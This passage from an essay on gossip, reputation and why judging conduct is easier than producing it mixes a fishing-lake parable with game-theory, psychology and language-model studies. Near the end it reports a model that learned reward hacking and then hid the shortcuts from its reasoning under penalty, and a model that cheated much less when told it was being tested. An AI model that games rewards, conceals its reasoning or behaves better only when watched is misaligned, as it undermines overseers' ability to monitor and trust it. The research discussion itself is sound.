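Deterrence, partner choice and teaching all depend on gossip being reasonably accurate, as *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* stresses. If Jonas calls people selfish at random, his gossip gives Viktor no reason to behave well and teaches Ines nothing. Most models of indirect reciprocity assume that people report honestly, but *Tit for Tattling* (Odouard and Price, 2022) lets the rules for acting and the rules for talking evolve together.

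In Odouard and Price's first model, players meet a new partner each round. Each decides whether to help the other, then labels them good or bad for their next partner to see. Everyone starts out using stern judging, which Odouard and Price call an aligned norm because it rewards exactly the behaviour it prescribes.

The arrangement is unstable because a player's own remarks don't affect how others treat her. Someone who calls everyone good earns as much as an honest judge, so such people can become common. Also, if everyone helps, nobody has a bad label, so unconditional helpers go unnoticed and can spread by chance, as they did in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations.

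The second model penalizes lying. In each round, a player has a probability *p* of being an observer instead of meeting a partner. An observer watches another player and labels that player good if she agrees with the label the player gave, and bad if she doesn't. This replaces any label the player received for her own actions. Staying silent counts as disagreement, and observers can themselves be observed. Players also make occasional mistakes, which ensures that bad labels exist and that people who ignore them can be detected.

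A player who gives a false label now loses, on average,

*p* × [(1 − *p*)*k* / (1 − *p*(1 − *p*)*k*)] × (1 − 2*e*)*b*.

The first term is the chance that someone is watching. The term in square brackets accounts for the chance that a later label replaces the bad one before it does harm, and for a discount factor of *k* per round. The last term is the help the liar can expect to lose, where *e* is the chance that a mistake by the labeller or the next partner reverses the intended response.

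With *b* = 5, *c* = 1, *k* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.04, a player loses about 0.4 points by lying if the chance of being watched, *p*, is one in ten, and almost 0.8 if it is one in five. But too much watching discourages helping, because each label for honesty replaces a label for helping. If *p* is above about 0.57, selfish players gain by refusing to help good partners.

Odouard and Price prove that, within certain limits on *p*, *k* and *e*, any player who departs from the honest, cooperative strategy does worse than the rest. The proof assumes that nobody gains by lying. If a false rumour about a rival earned Jonas half a point, he would spread it when the chance of being watched was one in ten, but not when it was one in five. The proof also assumes an infinite population in which everyone else already follows the rules, so it shows how an honest community could stay honest but not how it became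 honest. Each player also has a single label that everyone accepts, which excludes the private disagreements that gossip might help to settle.

People do seem to judge gossipers somewhat as the observers do. Baumeister and colleagues describe experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which participants read stories about people gossiping. The participants judged gossipers harshly for talking out of self-interest, but not for warning others that someone had broken a rule. In one experiment, men also disapproved of a person who kept quiet when the information would have been useful to someone else. But the participants knew the gossiper's motives from the story, and Ines would usually have to guess.

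In daily life, people seem to check very little of the gossip they hear. Participants in a study by Dores Cruz and colleagues rated the gossip they heard at 6.4 out of 7 for truth, and considered 63% of it definitely true. They were slightly more doubtful when the speaker and the target had conflicting interests. Hearing the same gossip from more sources made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that cross-checking keeps gossip honest, although most ratings were already so high that confirmation could hardly have raised them.

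Speakers also choose their listeners. Participants valued their relationship with the person they were gossiping with at an average of 71 out of 100, and their relationship with the target at 48. When the gossip was about someone breaking a norm, both speaker and listener tended to have a weaker relationship with the target. If Jonas tells a false story about Viktor, he will probably tell it to someone who has little reason to defend Viktor. Odouard and Price's result requires that speakers do not know whether anyone is checking, and that uncertainty is much less likely in a quiet conversation between friends.

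### Why people bother to gossip

Honest gossip benefits people who did nothing to produce it. If Jonas warns everyone at the lake about Viktor, they can all avoid being cheated, but Jonas risks Viktor finding out who talked, so a selfish person would leave the warning to someone else. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* also describes gossip as a punishment that takes little effort but carries some risk.

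Gossip is less risky than confrontation, which may be why people use it so much. Molho and Wu describe a study of daily life in which gossip was the most common response to offences, followed by confrontation and then avoidance. They also cite a field experiment in which about a quarter of onlookers directly punished someone for littering, but far fewer did so when they could withhold help instead.

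Some people may gossip because they care about others. Grayson and colleagues cite evidence that people with strong prosocial values are especially likely to gossip about antisocial behaviour. They also cite Pan and colleagues (2024) to support the view that people gossip to protect their community and succeed in doing so. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* limits the benefit to gossip with such motives.

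Speaking up can also benefit the speaker. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that people gain status by telling stories that show they understand the rules. The researchers report in Scientific American that people place more trust in those who condemn clearly unethical behaviour, and choose them more often as partners. If so, Jonas's warning about Viktor improves Jonas's reputation and damages Viktor's, which gives Jonas a reason to speak up even if he cares little about the others. It also gives him a reason to condemn people more often than they deserve.

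Wittek and Giardini (2023), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, doubt that such motives lie behind most gossip. They argue that people gossip mainly because they enjoy it, and that gossip strongly affects reputation only when people are thinking about what is right. Baumeister and colleagues agree that gossipers need not intend to teach anyone, but think this matters little. They compare gossip to sex, which leads to reproduction even though people often want it for other reasons. Dores Cruz and colleagues' results give this view some support, since ordinary gossip was associated with changes in how listeners valued the people they heard about. A direct test would have to compare whether listeners treat the target differently when gossip is told for fun and when it is told as a warning.

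## Why judging conduct is often easier than producing good conduct

People who gossip often judge things they could not have done themselves. Ines can say that Tomas shared out a catch fairly even if she would have divided it badly herself. If people could recognise only the good conduct they could already produce, their praise and blame might spread that conduct around the lake, but they would never pick out anything better.

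Computer scientists use the term generation-verification gap for the difference between how well someone can check a solution and how well they can produce one. One might expect a similar gap in conduct, partly because judging an act can require knowing less and giving up less than acting well does.

### Outcomes, standards and search

Suppose Tomas has twelve fish of different sizes to divide among three families, and everyone agrees that the piles should weigh about the same. Ines judges the result by weighing each pile.

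Ines can judge the piles without knowing how Tomas arrived at them. He may have weighed every fish, guessed by eye or copied his grandmother. Her verdict is an outcome-based judgement, which depends on what an act led to, not on how or why the actor did it. Such a judgement needs an outcome that the judge can see. Ines can weigh the piles today, but the effect of throwing small fish back may take years to appear.

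She also needs a standard. "Equal weight" is an abstract standard, one that people can apply to many acts but that doesn't specify any particular act. It works for any catch, or for firewood, but it doesn't specify which fish Tomas should put where. A group can therefore teach its standards in a few words and still leave people unsure what to do.

Tomas has to search through 3¹² = 531,441 possible divisions, since each of the 12 fish can go to any of three families, while Ines has to examine only one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, point out that any judge could become a producer by proposing solutions and testing each one, so producing is harder because of the time the search takes. At one division a minute, Ines would need about a year without sleep to try them all.

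She would probably finish much sooner, because more than one division is acceptable. If one in every thousand is close enough to equal, blind guessing takes a thousand tries on average. Tomas can also do better than guess. If he starts with the largest fish and always adds the next largest to the lightest pile, he will usually come close on the first try. The size of the gap therefore depends on how rare good acts are and whether the actor has a shortcut for finding one.

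Someone can know enough to judge an act without knowing enough to produce it if the outcome is visible, the standard is clear, and good acts are hard to find. But plenty of conduct doesn't meet all three conditions.

### Who pays for the act

Tomas may know exactly how to divide the fish fairly and still keep the largest for himself. Ines gives up nothing by saying that he should have shared it. Both of them know what to do, so judging is easier here only because acting well requires a sacrifice that Tomas may be unwilling to make. The promise of praise can make up for that sacrifice, but he couldn't learn from it how to act well if he didn't already know, so a lack of knowledge needs a different remedy.

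In a 1997 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested people's willingness to act fairly. They asked 20 people to assign one task to themselves and another to a second participant, who did not really exist. One task had a positive consequence for whoever did it, and the other had none. People could flip a coin to decide, but ten chose not to, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. Of the ten who did flip, nine also got the better task. A fair coin would favour nine or more people out of ten only about 1% of the time, so several of those who lost the flip must have ignored or changed the result.

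Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, uses "moral hypocrisy" to mean the desire to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. He contrasts this with moral integrity, the desire to actually be moral, for which he says his experiments found little evidence.

In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and other colleagues labelled the coin clearly in case people were unknowingly misreading it in their own favour, but the results were still unfair. They became fair when the researchers made people self-aware, which led them to compare their behaviour with their standards. But this worked only if people had moral standards in mind before they acted. Otherwise, self-aware participants adjusted their standards to fit their behaviour and acted less morally.

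People who flipped a coin and then took the better task also rated their conduct as more moral than people who took it without flipping did. In 2002, Batson and two colleagues found no support for the idea that the higher ratings came from people who had won the flip honestly, or that people falsified the flip because social standards weren't prominent enough in their minds.

Flipping a coin and then ignoring it is harder to defend than simply keeping the better task, which somebody has to have. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, found the same pattern with money. In three studies with 256 participants, people were willing to let a coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. People also did the right thing when their choice had no consequences but not when it affected what they earned, so ignorance of what was right can't explain the difference.

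These experiments show that people may not do the fair thing even when they know what it is and want to look fair. They mostly concern people's own conduct, so they don't show how well bystanders judge. But an uninvolved judge such as Ines has no payoff to protect, so has less reason to bend the standard.

### Judging and producing in language models

People who behave badly may not know what is right or may not be willing to do it, and it is hard to tell which. Knowledge and willingness are easier to separate in language models, because answering a question correctly doesn't require a model to give anything up.

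In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models facts they could not have seen before, such as the cure for an invented disease. They trained eight openly available models on ten paraphrases of each of 150 facts. Then they tested whether each model could name the cure, and separately whether it could accept the right cure and reject a wrong one. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they could supply them, though the gap usually closed with enough training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to supply answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly.

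They also tested GPT 5.4, then one of OpenAI's flagship models, on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown scores, it accepted right ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. The first figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because a model that knew nothing could get half the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, but would hardly ever guess a score correctly.

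Davidson and colleagues offer a better comparison. Two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model judges each answer separately. It accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time, and does the reverse 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. If the two people settled those cases by tossing a coin, they would reach the right answer 84% of the time overall. Part of the improvement over 50% comes from the people, who have already narrowed the possible scores to two.

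The gap appeared only where a model had some knowledge but not enough. Models could easily supply and judge share prices from recent years, which people write about constantly. They often could do neither with winning lottery numbers, which few people write about. Judging was less reliable than supplying after the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then supplied only the new answer but accepted the old one too. Similarly, a person who has adopted a new custom might still approve of the old one.

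Finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, is more like searching for a good act than recalling a fact is. This makes it a better test of the idea that searching is harder than checking. Suppose a boat has to call at each of twelve jetties and return to where it started, using only the channels that are deep enough. There are almost 20 million possible routes, but checking one only requires looking at its twelve legs.

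Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small language model on pairs of routes through a network to score the valid route above the invalid one. On networks it had not seen, it ranked the pair correctly 99.3% of the time, but it produced no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

This is possible because of how the model scores a route. The score measures how much more likely the model is to write that route than it was before training. If the model originally had a one in a billion chance of writing a valid route, training might raise this to three in a billion. That can be enough to rank valid routes above invalid ones, but the model will still almost never write one. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin *δ* while its chance of producing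 a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of

e^(*δ*/*β*),

where *β* sets the scale of the scores. With *δ* equal to *β*, the factor is about 2.7, however hard the task. The proof shows that a model need not learn to produce good answers in order to judge them, at least when the line between good and bad is as sharp as it is for routes.

Groups often try to settle in advance what they will accept. The harbour master might list the permitted nets, for example. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that can judge cases can also write such lists. They gave models fifteen words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fitted. Both tasks were scored from 0 to 1, and a model scored high only if it included most of the right words and few wrong ones.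 The largest of the four main models, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing. The smallest scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing.

The models had the same words and the same rule in both tasks, so a lack of information can't explain the difference. With rules about numbers, such as "is even", they scored 0.94 or above at judging but between 0.66 and 0.79 at listing. Four models that were good at judging whether a computer program was correct also did badly at writing tests for programs. On one benchmark, their tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, often because the models had invented requirements.

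Omissions from a list are also hard to correct. When Chen and colleagues added wrong words to lists of synonyms and removed correct ones, two mid-sized models reviewing the lists caught 71% and 86% of the additions but only 10% and 15% of the removals. A reviewer can question an entry that is on the page, but has to think of a missing one unaided. If the harbour master's list leaves out a good kind of net that nobody has invented yet, proofreading is unlikely to reveal the gap, but people who judge nets as they appear can approve of the new net when they see it.

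### When producing is easier than judging

Chen and colleagues also found a task on which models did better at producing than at judging. They asked three of the models to write the rule as a short computer program, which a computer then applied to the fifteen words. The programs scored between 0.98 and 1.00, while the same models scored 0.60 to 0.76 when they judged the words themselves. The rule was already in the question, so the models only had to restate it, and the computer applied it to every word without mistakes.

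Letting a model reason before answering helped in a similar way, probably because it could then apply the rule word by word. For GPT-5.1, reasoning raised the score for listing from 0.67 to 0.98 and nearly closed the gap. Reasoning helped less with tests of computer programs, where models had to work out from a description what each program should do. It narrowed the gap there for Claude Opus 4.8 but did not help GPT-5.1. A short rule that someone can follow mechanically therefore removes much of the advantage of judging, as Tomas's habit of adding each fish to the lightest pile does.

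Producing a good answer can also be easier than judging one when there are many good answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that a producer needs only one correct answer and can choose a clear case, while a judge may have to decide about borderline answers. Almost anyone on the lake can think of something kind to say to Petra. It is much harder to decide whether Jonas was being kind when he told her that her boat was unsafe.

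This may explain why Konstantinou and colleagues found that language models were better at writing a check of what a program should do than at deciding which of the checks they were shown were correct. A model that writes one check can pick an easy example, but a model that judges has to deal with whatever someone else has written. Chen and colleagues note that this finding seems to contradict their own, but they think the two are compatible because writing one good check is much easier than listing everything a good program may do.

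Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one when checking it takes as much work or knowledge as finding it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 language models on nine kinds of problem, having them judge their own and one another's answers. Judging improved the results most for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less with multiplying large tables of numbers, which had no shortcut for checking, and with questions that needed specialised knowledge. If Tomas gives a sick neighbour medicine, Ines may need to know as much as a doctor to judge his choice before the neighbour recovers or gets worse.

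Lu and colleagues' results for knowledge questions seem to conflict with the gap that Davidson and colleagues found for facts, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues compared how often a model gave the right answer with how often it judged a supplied answer correctly, while Lu and colleagues measured how much answers improved when a judge filtered them. If a model produces a plausible wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, a judge that doesn't know it either may well accept the wrong answer.

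Judging a solution to a hard reasoning problem is usually easier than producing one, but not always. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models attempted difficult, open-ended mathematics problems and then checked each step of their own solutions. The share of steps they judged accurately was higher than the share they had got right on all but a few problems. A model that called every step correct would have made these two shares equal, so the checking added information. The comparison does not show how much a model could improve its solutions with that information.

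*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) poses the broadest challenge to the idea that judging is easier than producing. It argued that language and image models can produce impressive work without a matching level of understanding, and found strong support for this in both kinds of model, though the results varied by task. One possible explanation is that training on human work lets a model reproduce what people have already found by searching. Similarly, a child from a fishing family might handle nets well by habit but be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar method is any good. People who inherit good customs may therefore find it easier to follow them than to judge the alternatives, and judging should have the greatest advantage over producing when the conduct is new to everyone.

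### What a group can find by trying and judging

Suppose people on the lake try out new ways of fishing, sharing and settling quarrels, and 5% of what they try is good. Jonas judges correctly 90% of the time, about good and bad acts alike. Ines is equally accurate and makes her mistakes independently of his. This is what happens to 10,000 acts:

| | Good acts | Bad acts | Chance that an act is good |
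|---|---|---|---|
| Everything people try | 500 | 9,500 | 0.05 |
| Acts that Jonas approves | 450 | 950 | 0.32 |
| Acts that Jonas and Ines both approve | 405 | 95 | 0.81 |

Although Jonas is usually right, most of the acts he approves are bad. He approves only 10% of bad acts and 90% of good ones, but bad acts are so common that most of his approvals still go to them. Requiring Ines's approval as well removes nine-tenths of the bad acts Jonas approved and only a tenth of the good ones. A third independent approval would raise the chance that an approved act is good to 0.97.

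Adding judges also means rejecting more good acts. Jonas alone rejects 50 of the 500 good acts, while he and Ines together reject 95. The group has to try about 20 acts for each one that both approve, compared with seven for Jonas alone, and someone has to live with the results of the bad ones.

Lu and colleagues use the same reasoning to predict how much a judge can improve a model's answers. If a model keeps generating answers until the judge accepts one, the chance that the final answer is right approaches the proportion of accepted answers that are right. They tested this on 144 pairs of producers and judges, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and the prediction became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

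Neither Jonas nor Ines has to think of a good act in advance. They only have to recognise one when somebody tries it, perhaps by accident. With a perfectly reliable judge, according to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), the chance of finding at least one good answer in *k* tries is about

1 − e^(−*pk*),

where *p* is the share of tries that are good. With *p* = 0.05, the chance is 63% after 20 tries and 95% after 60. Picking the most common answer does not improve in the same way, because a plausible mistake can be more common than the truth. If most families on the lake share their catch badly, a newcomer who copies the majority will do so too, however many families she watches.

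Judgement is even more useful when people can improve an act one part at a time. Suppose a way of sharing the catch has four parts, such as who divides the fish and who chooses first, each with ten options, and only one of the 10,000 combinations is best. If each improvement is visible by itself, people can try the ten options for one part, keep the one that judges like best and move on to the next. They will reach the best combination after at most 40 trials, and it may be one that no judge would have thought of. This fails if the parts work only in combination, because judges would then see no improvement until all four were right.

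Motwani and colleagues showed that a model can improve through its own judgements, even in creative writing, where standards are vague. A small model wrote several stories for each prompt, and a fixed copy of the original model compared them in pairs. Training rewarded the stories that won. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time.

The researchers had to give the judge a new criterion, such as a coherent plot or natural dialogue, every 100 training steps until there were 13. When they used a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores instead, the scores kept rising but the stories did not steadily improve, because the model learned to exploit the judge's biases.

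They also give a formula for the average improvement from having a judge choose between two attempts. It equals the average difference in quality between them, multiplied by the judge's skill. Skill is the chance of picking the better attempt minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If quality runs from 0 to 1, attempts differ by 0.4 on average and the judge picks the better one 90% of the time, the judge's skill is 0.4 and the average gain is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If every family shares its catch in the same way, the difference is zero and even a perfect judge adds nothing. If actors find conduct that fools the judge, skill can become negative, and following the judge's verdict is then worse than choosing at random.

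Several judges help a group less when they make the same mistakes. The calculation for Jonas and Ines depends on how often their mistakes coincide, regardless of whether the cause is luck, hidden harm or misleading appearances. Suppose Ines repeats Jonas's verdict a fifth of the time and judges independently otherwise. An act that both approve is then good with probability 0.61, not 0.81. If she repeats him half the time, the probability falls to 0.45, and if she always does, it is back to 0.32.

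Judges can make the same errors without copying each other. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each answered more than 90% of questions about share prices correctly, but their mistakes coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict. If Jonas and Ines were wrong about the same acts only twice as often as chance predicts, their joint approval would be worth 0.68.

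Judging also works better when the judge differs from the actor. Lu and colleagues found that models accepted more wrong answers from models whose answers resembled their own, and that judges from a different model family usually helped more. Neighbours who all grew up praising people for fishing in the reeds will tend to fish there and approve of others who do. Another neighbour's approval then adds little evidence that the practice is good, and it may take an outsider to notice the mistake.

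Gossip creates the same difficulty when it makes people's opinions more alike, as in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model. Ten people who praise a new way of sharing may all be repeating Jonas's opinion. Ines's approval of Tomas's piles is better evidence if she weighed them before she heard what Jonas thought.

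## When judgement rewards the wrong conduct

Several people can judge independently and still reward the wrong conduct if they all look at the wrong thing. They may give others credit for being lucky or for seeming good, resent those who give the most, or enforce a custom that helps nobody.

### Luck

One stormy night, Viktor and Petra moor their boats with the same careless knot. Viktor's boat stays put, but Petra's breaks loose and smashes into Ines's. The neighbours are furious with Petra and say nothing to Viktor.

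Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases where luck affects how we judge someone's conduct. *Do You Feel the Same?* (Frisch, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) takes an early example from Adam Smith, in which a man carelessly throws a stone over a wall into a street. If the stone kills someone, we feel that the man deserves punishment. If it hits nobody, executing him would shock us, although he was just as reckless.

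Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested the effect of luck on judgement in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In one case, students read about a doctor who decided to operate on a man with heart trouble, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. They rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when he died. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected the ratings anyway.

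In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), Fiery Cushman varied whether a person wanted to cause harm, expected to cause it and did cause it. Participants judged how wrong the act was mostly by what the person wanted and expected, but their judgements of blame and punishment also depended heavily on whether the person caused harm. The neighbours might therefore agree that Petra's knot was no worse than Viktor's and still think that only she should pay.

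Frisch and colleagues expected outcomes to sway victims more than bystanders, and offenders less. They asked 950 people in three experiments to imagine themselves in one of these roles, and found that outcomes affected moral judgement about equally in all three roles. This is some evidence that the neighbours aren't simply taking Ines's side. But Frisch and colleagues also cite studies in which most people saw no moral difference between the lucky and the unlucky actor.

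Outcomes can be useful evidence when the judge did not see the act. Suppose half the fishers tie careless knots, and a boat breaks loose on 10% of stormy nights with a careless knot and 1% with a careful one. When a boat breaks loose, the chance that its owner was careless rises from 0.5 to 0.91. When a boat stays put, the chance falls only to 0.48. But if Jonas inspected both knots before the storm, he already knows both were careless, and he learns nothing more about either owner from the damage. The students who judged the doctor were in much the same position as Jonas.

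Another defence of judging by outcomes is that they are harder to fake than intentions. Petra can swear that she meant to tie a good knot, and nobody can prove otherwise, but she can't hide the hole in Ines's boat. Penalties for damage can also encourage care without anyone inspecting knots. With a fine of 10 points, a careless fisher loses an average of 1 point per stormy night and a careful one loses 0.1, so being careful is worthwhile if the extra effort is less of a burden than losing 0.9 points a night.

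This works for fishers who know the odds. One who learns only from experience will get away with a careless knot on nine stormy nights out of ten. People who hear about Petra may also conclude only that she is a menace, and so learn less than they would from criticism of the knot. The neighbours should therefore judge the knots before the storm where possible. Otherwise they can wait for more evidence. On average, a careless fisher's boat will break loose about five times in 50 stormy nights, and a careful fisher's about once in 100.

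*Actions Speak Louder Than Outcomes in Judgments of Prosocial Behavior* (Yudkin, Prosser and Crockett, 2019) reports three experiments on how people judge good deeds. How much a deed helped others and how good it felt to perform both affected how much praise people thought it deserved, but the feeling mattered more. The experiments did not show the same pattern for harmful deeds.

*A Theory of Moral Praise* reviews 22 papers that compare praise with blame, 20 of which report differences of the kind Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro expected. The size of the outcome, and whether the actor caused or intended it, generally affect blame more than praise. Praise depends more on the actor's motives and character. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people are more careful with blame because blaming someone wrongly could ruin a friendship or provoke retaliation, whereas undeserved praise does little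 damage.

Undeserved praise can do harm by encouraging the wrong conduct. Studies have found that people give more moral credit for donating time than for donating money, even when they accept that money would often do more good. They also think less of donors who choose a charity for its cost-effectiveness than of those who choose out of empathy. A person who wants praise may therefore do better to spend a day clumsily mending a neighbour's net than to pay an expert to mend it properly in an hour.

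### Pleasing the judge

A judge can reward only what she notices, so an actor can earn praise either by behaving better or by making a better impression. Batson's participants tried to make a better impression by flipping a coin, then ignored the result. They did this knowingly, but an actor who learns by trial and error can also learn to improve the impression he makes rather than his behaviour, without any plan to deceive.

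Social media gives people frequent, countable approval. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million of their tweets, and ran two experiments with 240 people in total. They report that people whose outrage had earned likes and shares were more likely to express outrage again, as reinforcement learning predicts. They also report that people matched the amount of outrage that was usual in their network, which suggests that people were learning a norm.

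A like rewards the person who posted, while other people's posts, and the likes they receive, teach an onlooker what the group approves of. These two influences can substitute for each other. According to the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, likes and shares had the most influence on people in politically moderate networks. This is probably because someone surrounded by angry posts already knows that anger is welcome there, so she learns little from one more like.

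The experiments matter because the tweets alone could not show that likes caused the outrage, since a scandal could increase both. Outrage is not always the wrong conduct. Molly Crockett, the senior researcher, points out that it plays a crucial part in social and political change. But people can reward an angry post without checking whether the anger is justified or helps anyone.

Angry language also spreads. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites earlier work by Brady and others, which found that each word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected number of retweets by about 20%. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that readers overestimate how outraged individuals are, which leads them to overestimate the outrage of the whole group and to believe that hostility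 is more normal than it is.

Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, studied 532,197 comments on online petitions and found that named commenters were more aggressive than anonymous ones. They see such aggression as a way of enforcing norms. If they are right, people who want credit for defending a norm have a reason to sign their comments, and making people answerable for their words could increase the aggression.

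Blame can also lead people to hide what they did. Suppose Jonas scolds Viktor every time Viktor mentions keeping small fish. Viktor can avoid the scolding by throwing small fish back, but he can also avoid it by keeping them and not telling Jonas.

Something similar happened when Google trained a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such models sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. The passage, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these figures:

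| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs of them did, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the omissions, although a small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

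The comparison suggests hiding the written reasoning from whatever hands out the penalty. Similarly, if Jonas wants to keep learning from what Viktor tells him, he should respond to the fish he finds in Viktor's boat and not punish Viktor for confessing.

Judges also need to know how actors behave when nobody seems to be judging. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave an Anthropic language model a task it often cheated on. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version of the model (57% and 53%). The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an announced test of such a model will make it look more honest than it is.

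### Resentment and suspicion of the generous

People can also be punished for good conduct that others see. In a public goods game run by Craig Parks and Asako Stone, players could vote to expel other members, and they expelled the most generous as often as the worst free-riders. One player complained that a generous member "makes us all look bad."

The remark suggests that people judge one another by comparison. If Marta starts throwing back twice as many fish as Jonas, he looks greedier than before, although he has changed nothing. Two other experiments support this. People outside the game, who had no reputation at stake, rarely punished generous players. Generous players were punished most often when the players were also being compared as possible partners for a later game.

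Observers may also suspect that a generous person wants something in return, and they have some reason to, because people often give more when others are watching. If sincere people always give and calculating people give only when someone can see them, only a private gift that is discovered later shows that the giver is sincere.

But suspicion of people who gain from doing good can go too far. George Newman and Daylian Cain found that people often judge someone who benefits personally from doing good more harshly than someone who does no good at all. If Petra opens a repair shop and mends poor families' boats for free to attract customers, she may get less credit than a rival who does no free repairs. Her neighbours would then discourage the kind of help that pays for itself and could continue for years.

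People seem to anticipate such reactions. Donors are more likely to remain anonymous when their gifts are especially large, and public recognition can make people less willing to give blood. In a review of many experiments, being observed made people slightly more generous on average, but the effect varied greatly with the situation.

Hiding a good deed protects the person who did it from resentment, but it also keeps others from learning from it. If Marta throws her fish back only when no other boat is near, a newcomer like Ines will think nobody does it. When people learn that someone gave anonymously, they may copy the anonymity. On one fundraising site, anonymous donations led later donors to hide their own.

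People are more likely to get credit for a good deed if the judge is not competing with them and if someone else reports it. Consumers think less of a company's good works when they learn of them from its own advertising than from another source. If the same is true of people, Marta's reputation will benefit more from Jonas's remark to Ines than from anything she could say herself. Companies that explain how their good works help the business also tend to get better evaluations than those that emphasise morality, perhaps because they avoid accusations of hypocrisy. Petra might therefore benefit from admitting that she hopes the free repairs will bring in customers.

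### Norms that help nobody

People who judge others can enforce a bad norm even when they see the act clearly and feel no envy. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992) used a mathematical model to show how.

Suppose every family on the lake must stay ashore on the calmest day of each week, for no good reason, and loses 1 point by doing so. If a family goes fishing that day, the others punish it by taking 3 points. Each family that joins in the punishment loses half a point, but any that refuses loses 3. Marta therefore loses less by staying ashore than by fishing, and if Viktor goes fishing, she loses less by punishing him than by leaving him alone. Neither comparison depends on whether the custom is useful.

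Boyd and Richerson call a strategy moralistic if the people who follow it comply with the norm, punish those who don't, and punish those who fail to punish. If such people are common and the punishment is severe enough, they can keep almost any burdensome behaviour stable, whether it helps or harms the group. Punishing others need not be much of a burden, because when nearly everyone complies there is hardly anyone to punish.

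In the model, punishment can also persist in a way that does depend on the norm being useful. If one person gains more from everyone else's cooperation than she loses by coercing them all, she benefits from punishing even if nobody helps. Punishers can then survive alongside people who cooperate only after someone punishes them. A useless custom gives nobody such a gain, so it can't begin this way. In a large group, though, even a useful norm may not benefit any one person enough to outweigh what she would lose by coercing everybody.

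This result shows that bad norms can last, but not how often they arise. If only a few moralists lived in a population that ignored their custom, they would have to punish nearly everyone and would soon be worse off than their neighbours. Groups with useful norms may also prosper and attract imitators. But once a bad norm is common, nobody can abandon it alone without being punished, even if everyone would prefer to be rid of it. Artificial agents that learned to sanction one another have also settled on a norm that none of them preferred.

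The remedy is to judge the norm as well as the people who break it. If families on another lake fish on calm days and come to no harm, that is evidence against the custom. People can also ask one another privately whether they support it. Brady and colleagues found that people overestimate the outrage around them, which suggests that support for some norms may be weaker than it looks. On the lake, families may stay ashore because they fear neighbours who are staying ashore for the same reason. Someone still has to be able to question the norm without being punished, which is difficult where people treat doubt as a refusal to enforce it.

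### Judging results or judging steps

A judge who looks only at results may reward luck, or an actor who has made the results look good. She could instead approve or disapprove of each step as the actor takes it. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on artificial agents.

Because an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent also counts rewards many steps later, it can learn to spend an early step making a later judgement easier to pass. A MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

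immediate reward + approval,

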